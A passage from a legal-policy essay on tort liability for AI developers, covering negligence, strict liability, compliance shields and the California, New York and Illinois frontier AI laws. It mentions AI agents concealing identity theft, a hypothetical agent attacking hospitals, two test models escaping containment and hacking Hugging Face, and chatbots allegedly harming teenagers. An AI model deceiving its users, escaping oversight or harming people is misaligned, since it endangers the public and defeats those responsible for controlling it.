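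Ball also sketched a system in which AI programs would negotiate a contract for each business customer, and participating developers would be immune from tort claims. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the main question about SB 1047 was what a careless developer owes to people who have no contract with it. Ball had suggested that the contracts could provide compensation for such people, but a patient who died after an attack on a hospital would have had no part in negotiating the terms.

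Ball conceded that liability does little to make companies guard against catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. If he is right, a shield would weaken deterrence against the worst disasters only slightly, but it would still leave the victims without compensation.

### Whether negligence law can reach a decision to release

Eight days after Frazier's article appeared, Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the government's lack of expertise. If officials know too little to write good rules, Weil argued, the law should rely on the companies, which know more, and make them pay for the harm their choices cause. Legislators have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they can require expensive precautions, while courts can wait until an injury happens and assess it then. A company that must pay for harm also has a reason to look for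 dangers the regulators missed.

Under strict liability, states could still disagree about which models and which injuries the rule covers, and Ball noted that many of them already cap damages. Weil therefore went too far in claiming that strict liability would entirely avoid Frazier's patchwork because it gives states no list of precautions to disagree about.

Weil disagrees with defenders of negligence mainly about what a court will examine. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. They do not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have been safer for everyone else. Weil expected courts to be just as narrow in suits against AI developers, asking whether the company had used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built that kind of model.

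He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to fill part of this gap. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals strangers' identities and hides what it has done. The user had no way of knowing, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution that would have prevented the theft. The bill would make the developer liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

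In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's account of negligence. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly find that a developer should not have released a model whose dangers it could not control. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

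Ramakrishnan shows that courts can examine a decision to release a product, but *Lance* concerned a drug that nobody should have taken. A frontier model usually has millions of satisfied users, and a jury may hesitate to find that the company should not have released it at all. Weil could therefore be right about how most cases would turn out, even if wrong about the law.

### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

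A legislature can give compliance more weight than ordinary evidence without making it a complete defense. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), often called the Colorado AI Act, took this approach to discrimination rather than physical injury. It covered AI systems that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers of these systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination.

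The act required developers to document their systems' data, limits and known risks, and required businesses using the systems to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact every year. If a company met these requirements, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the Attorney General proved otherwise. The presumption in California's section 669 works in the opposite direction, against a person who broke the law. SB 1047's four factors would have created no presumption for either side.

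Colorado's presumption of reasonable care applied only in enforcement actions by the Attorney General, so a rejected job applicant who sued under another law would not have had to overcome it. The drafting was also circular, because a company had to comply with the whole section to earn the presumption, and the section included the duty of reasonable care itself. A court would probably have read the condition as requiring only the documents and assessments, because otherwise the presumption would have had no effect.

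No court had to decide, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. Legislators had delayed it from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged it in federal court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, and to offer corrections and human review if the decision goes against them.

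The replacement law drops both the general duty of reasonable care and the presumption. Compliance with it is not a defense to violations of other laws, and existing remedies, including product liability, remain available. Colorado reduced both companies' obligations and their protection. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) traces the change to criticism from industry, negotiations among interested groups and federal pressure. The repeal is therefore poor evidence about whether a presumption of care would work.

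### A worked example

To compare how each rule affects a developer's choices, suppose a statute requires a safety test that costs $2 million. After the test, a model still carries $12 million of expected harm. The developer could also monitor its customers for signs of an attack, which the statute does not require. Monitoring would cost another $3 million and cut the expected harm to $6 million, for a net gain to society of $3 million.

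The table shows the developer's combined expected costs for precautions and damages, in millions of dollars. In the negligence row, the jury holds a developer that lacks monitoring liable for all the harm and clears one that has it.

| Rule | Pays losses in full: test only | Pays losses in full: test and monitoring | Pays a fifth of losses: test only | Pays a fifth of losses: test and monitoring |
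|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shield for compliance | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Negligence, with compliance as evidence | 14 | 5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Strict liability | 14 | 11 | 4.4 | 6.2 |

Under a full shield, like the one Michigan once gave drug makers, the developer saves $3 million by skipping the monitoring, and the victims bear all $12 million of expected harm. If the developer can pay its losses in full, monitoring is cheaper for it under both negligence and strict liability. The victims bear the remaining $6 million of expected harm under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

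The negligence result depends on how much weight the jury gives compliance. Suppose the developer runs the required test, skips the monitoring and has only a one-in-five chance of losing in court. Its expected damages fall to $2.4 million, and skipping the monitoring becomes cheaper. Monitoring saves money only if the chance of losing is above one in four. A presumption like Colorado's would lower that chance if a legislature extended it to injury suits. Compliance can therefore discourage extra precautions even when it is only evidence, if juries give it enough weight.

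If the developer's assets and insurance can cover only a fifth of any loss, neither rule gives it a financial reason to monitor, even though monitoring would prevent more harm than it costs. Without monitoring, the developer expects to pay $4.4 million under either rule. With monitoring, it expects to pay $5 million under negligence and $6.2 million under strict liability, where it still owes a fifth of the remaining harm.

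Strict liability gives the developer less reason to take care here than negligence does. The developer would monitor under negligence if it could pay more than a quarter of any loss, but under strict liability only if it could pay more than half. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can choose between a release with a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to choose the safer release, whereas under negligence, extra care might persuade a jury not to hold it liable.

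This advantage disappears in the monitoring example if the jury makes a careless developer pay only for the $6 million of harm that monitoring would have prevented. The developer would then have to be able to pay more than half of any loss under negligence too.

Weil's insurance requirement addresses this problem. If an insurer covered every loss and charged $12 million without monitoring and $6 million with it, the developer would again save money by monitoring. But van der Merwe and colleagues noted that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may be unable to insure catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can estimate. The state could instead require monitoring and enforce the rule before an accident, but that works only if officials know that monitoring is worth requiring.

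### Ramakrishnan's change of view

Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about how far the law can rely on tort suits. In May 2024, he and his *Lawfare* co-authors wrote that tort law should play a secondary role, and that anyone forced to choose between it and regulation should probably choose regulation. On September 24, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued in a *Wall Street Journal* essay titled "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI" that detailed government commands might be premature, because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

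By 2026 he was calling advance regulation urgent. He explains in a footnote to the Yale article that people still understand little about AI safety, but that highly dangerous capabilities "are now emerging". The article cites Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

He also argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. A developer that tests for a danger and finds one has more evidence to hand over in a lawsuit than a developer that never ran the test. The results may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused her injury. They may also show that the company knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages.

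Makers of toxic substances have also been tempted to avoid testing for fear of lawsuits, but regulators can require them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan considers the existing rules for AI developers too weak to force testing and disclosure. He finds the problem especially troubling in AI because the developers employ most of the leading experts, and everyone else depends on them to discover the dangers. His argument rests on incentives and the history of other industries, not on a known case of an AI company avoiding a test for fear of a lawsuit.

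In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislators could counter developers' incentive to avoid finding out about risks by requiring them to investigate and document those risks, and by making that work count as evidence of care. SB 1047 would have done something similar, since rigorous investigation was one of its four factors. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability rules can do enough. He considers extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for directors who hired no independent auditors before a catastrophe. He thinks both ideas deserve study but would probably not outweigh the incentive.

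Strict liability would not solve the problem either, in his view. A developer can offer a model through its own servers, which can keep records of use, or publish it for anyone to download. If criminals use a downloaded copy, their victims will find it harder to prove which model was involved. This gives the developer a reason to publish the model even if doing so is more dangerous. A jury can treat choosing the riskier release as careless under negligence law, but strict liability adds no separate penalty for that choice, and the developer benefits from the missing evidence.

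Liability may even encourage recklessness after a disaster. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for injury suits. He now also wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to let officials or independent experts check their work before anyone gets hurt, but this is not an argument for a shield. In 2025 he and Ball wrote a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how such regulation might work. They suggested options ranging from requiring developers to disclose important facts about their riskiest activities to having the government supervise them as closely as it supervises nuclear plants.

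## Laws, bills and lawsuits after the veto

Since the veto of SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, these laws do not require developers to take reasonable care. Before settling on this approach, Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters.

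### From reasonable care to published plans

Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz had complained that SB 1047's liability provisions would stifle small companies. Senator Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* described it as weaker than SB 1047, though the industry lobbied against it too. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

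The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the counterpart of SB 1047's safety and security protocol. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it recognizes dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it prevents theft of its models, but the law does not prescribe the approach.

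Frontier developers must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework.

SB 53 does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Legislators wrote in the act's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the findings impose no duties. A plaintiff could still quote this passage as evidence of the act's purpose.

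New York's bill started closer to SB 1047. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. Its early text required developers to assess whether releasing a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Privacy Legislation in New York State*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says replaced much of the text with California's. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

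The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is slightly more demanding than SB 53. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects, and the company must report incidents within 72 hours. New York also penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

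### Illinois considers a shield

On February 4, 2026, State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have protected a developer from all liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release, and had published a report on the model when releasing it. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

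SB 3444 would have given AI developers a compliance defense without requiring any agency to approve their protocols. Michigan's old shield for drug makers, by contrast, applied only if the FDA had approved the drug. Under SB 3444, a company could have written a thin protocol, followed it, released a model with careless safeguards and kept its protection, as long as it was not reckless. It would not have lost that protection by abandoning the protocol the day after release.

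The bill included exceptions and alternatives to these conditions. A developer did not have to publish anything about a new model if it could not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

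The threshold for critical harm would have had the odd result of making it harder to hold a developer liable for a larger disaster. Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, attacked several hospitals. If 20 patients died, their families could sue the developer for ordinary negligence. If 200 died, the shield would apply, and the families would have to prove that the developer was reckless or had not met the publishing conditions.

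OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic came out against the bill in April. In Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, an Anthropic official called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

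Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. Courts apply this rule, known as strict liability, to activities such as blasting, but they have not applied it to AI development. But SB 3444 set a low standard even compared with ordinary negligence. Weil, who advocates strict liability, said developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

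OpenAI changed its position in May. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes written testimony in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." The bill never left committee. The last action in the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), is the bill's return to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

Both companies endorsed a different bill, SB 315, before it passed that month (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains no liability shield. It largely follows California's text but adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material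 deviations. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Either an injured person or the developer could use the report as evidence at trial, depending on whether its findings are favorable to the developer.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
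| Maximum penalty for breaking own framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Private right of action | No clause creating or denying one for injured people | Expressly denied | Expressly denied |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley had proposed expanding liability instead. Their AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 and referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability law over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

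### What the three laws leave to the courts

Illinois's SB 315 does not let anyone sue under the act itself, but section 30 preserves existing rights and remedies, including negligence suits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nearly identical clauses. The title of Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* is therefore misleading.

The New York and Illinois laws deny a private right of action, but their wording does not bar plaintiffs from using a violation to prove negligence. Negligence per se does not depend on a private right of action. A developer might argue that the two states meant to bar it as well, but legislators who want to do so can write a broader clause. California's consumer privacy law, for example, provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. None of the three frontier AI laws has such a provision.

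They give developers no general compliance defense either. Each provides that its duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other law, so compliance remains only evidence of care. All three let officials designate federal reporting rules that a developer can follow instead of the state's. A developer that does so is "deemed in compliance" with the corresponding state requirements but still owes the common-law duty of care.

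New York's RAISE Act has one clause aimed at injury disputes. It preserves a developer's ability to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm, but it does not make that argument a complete defense. The clause probably changes little, because a developer sued over a cyberattack, for example, would blame the attacker even without it.

If a court did accept one of these laws as the standard of care, the effect of a violation would depend on the state. California would apply the rebuttable presumption in section 669, and New York would apply the stricter rule of *Martin v. Herzog*. Illinois courts treat a violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

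### Can a company write its own standard of care?

Under all three laws, a company's most specific duty is to follow the framework it writes itself. None of the laws settles whether violating that framework can count as negligence per se.

In the earlier example, a developer promised to test whether its model could break into hospital networks, then skipped the test. The family of a patient who died could argue that the source of the promise does not matter, because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework, so skipping the test violates a state statute. Legislators often give legal force to standards that private bodies write, as when a building code adopts an engineering association's rules. The legislature also chose to penalize this violation.

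The building-code comparison helps the family less than it seems to. Officials can read an engineering standard before deciding that every builder should follow it. California's legislators instead required developers to keep promises that the legislators had not seen and that the companies can later rewrite. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission.

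The usual reason for borrowing a statute is also weaker here, because the legislature never decided that a prudent developer tests its models against hospital networks. Suppose two developers skip the same test and only one had promised to run it. Under negligence per se, the court would presume that the developer that had promised the test was careless and judge the other by the ordinary standard, although both had taken the same risk.

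Alternatively, the judge could let the jury consider the framework as evidence of what due care requires, without treating it as conclusive. The California Supreme Court took this approach to an employer's safety rules in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car. A judge seems more likely to choose this approach, because it avoids giving a private company's document the authority of a legislative decision. But *Dillenbeck* did not involve a statute ordering the employer to obey its own rules, so the family would have a serious argument for giving the framework more weight. If the judge treated the framework only as evidence, the family would lose the presumption and have to persuade the jury that skipping the test was careless.

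The family might never reach this question, because the three laws cover a narrower set of dangers than SB 1047 did. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." SB 1047 also covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. If a criminal used a model but directed the intrusion himself, a judge would probably find that none of the three laws was designed to prevent it. The family would have a stronger case if the attacker had released an agent that broke into the hospital by itself, but it would still have to explain why a law about mass casualties should apply to one death.

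In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already happened.

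In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that the request might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. The change would make negligence per se easier to argue after a similar attack. A company in Hugging Face's position could argue that legislators wrote the rule to protect businesses like it from this harm. It would still have to show an injury to person or property under section 669, and the parties could dispute whether stolen information qualifies.

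### Chatbot suits and the statutes behind them

Some of the best-known injury suits against AI companies concern conversations between chatbots and teenagers. The plaintiffs in these suits have looked to other statutes because the frontier AI laws are of little use to them.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot service, in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. Her complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* alleged that the company's chatbots had held sexual conversations with her son, and it included a claim of negligence per se based on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others go forward, including the negligence per se claim.

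At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had broken those laws or whether a violation had caused the boy's death. The ruling shows that a negligence per se claim against a chatbot company can survive a motion to dismiss when it rests on statutes that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

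The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after allegedly receiving coaching from ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their original complaint cited California's criminal ban on aiding a suicide in a claim under the state's unfair competition law. They pleaded negligence separately, without relying on the ban. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) mentions two of the later suits against OpenAI, one over a teenager's fatal overdose and one by the state of Florida.

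California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, lets anyone injured by a violation of its rules for companion chatbots sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. These plaintiffs do not need negligence per se, because the statute itself gives them a claim. SB 53, which the legislature passed the same year, includes no comparable right for people injured by frontier models.

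In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law requires chatbot companies to provide crisis support, age verification and parental controls. It also makes them liable if they fail to take "reasonable measures" against several kinds of harmful output, including content about self-harm and emotionally manipulative responses. An April draft would have let children harmed by violations sue, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations. Anthropic obtained an exemption on the ground that it does not allow users under 18.

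The duty to take reasonable measures has the same weakness as SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, because a plaintiff has to prove carelessness to prove the violation. The specific duties are more useful. California's *SB 1119* requires the company to write and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Unlike a frontier AI framework, this protocol has to include a minimum set by the legislature, which is that the chatbot must refer any user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

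If a company omitted that referral and a suicidal teenager died, the parents could point to a rule that legislators wrote to protect users like their child from this kind of death. They would satisfy the tests of class and harm far more easily than the hospital patient's family could under SB 53. Causation would still be hard to prove, because they would have to show that a referral would probably have changed what their child did.

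A company that had made the referral could offer its compliance as evidence of care. Whether that persuaded a jury would depend on the rest of the conversation. If the chatbot gave the teenager a crisis number and then discussed suicide methods, the parents could argue that a careful company would have made it stop. Compliance with SB 53 would help the company even less, because that law's framework deals with mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. A jury would learn little from it about how the company protected a suicidal child.
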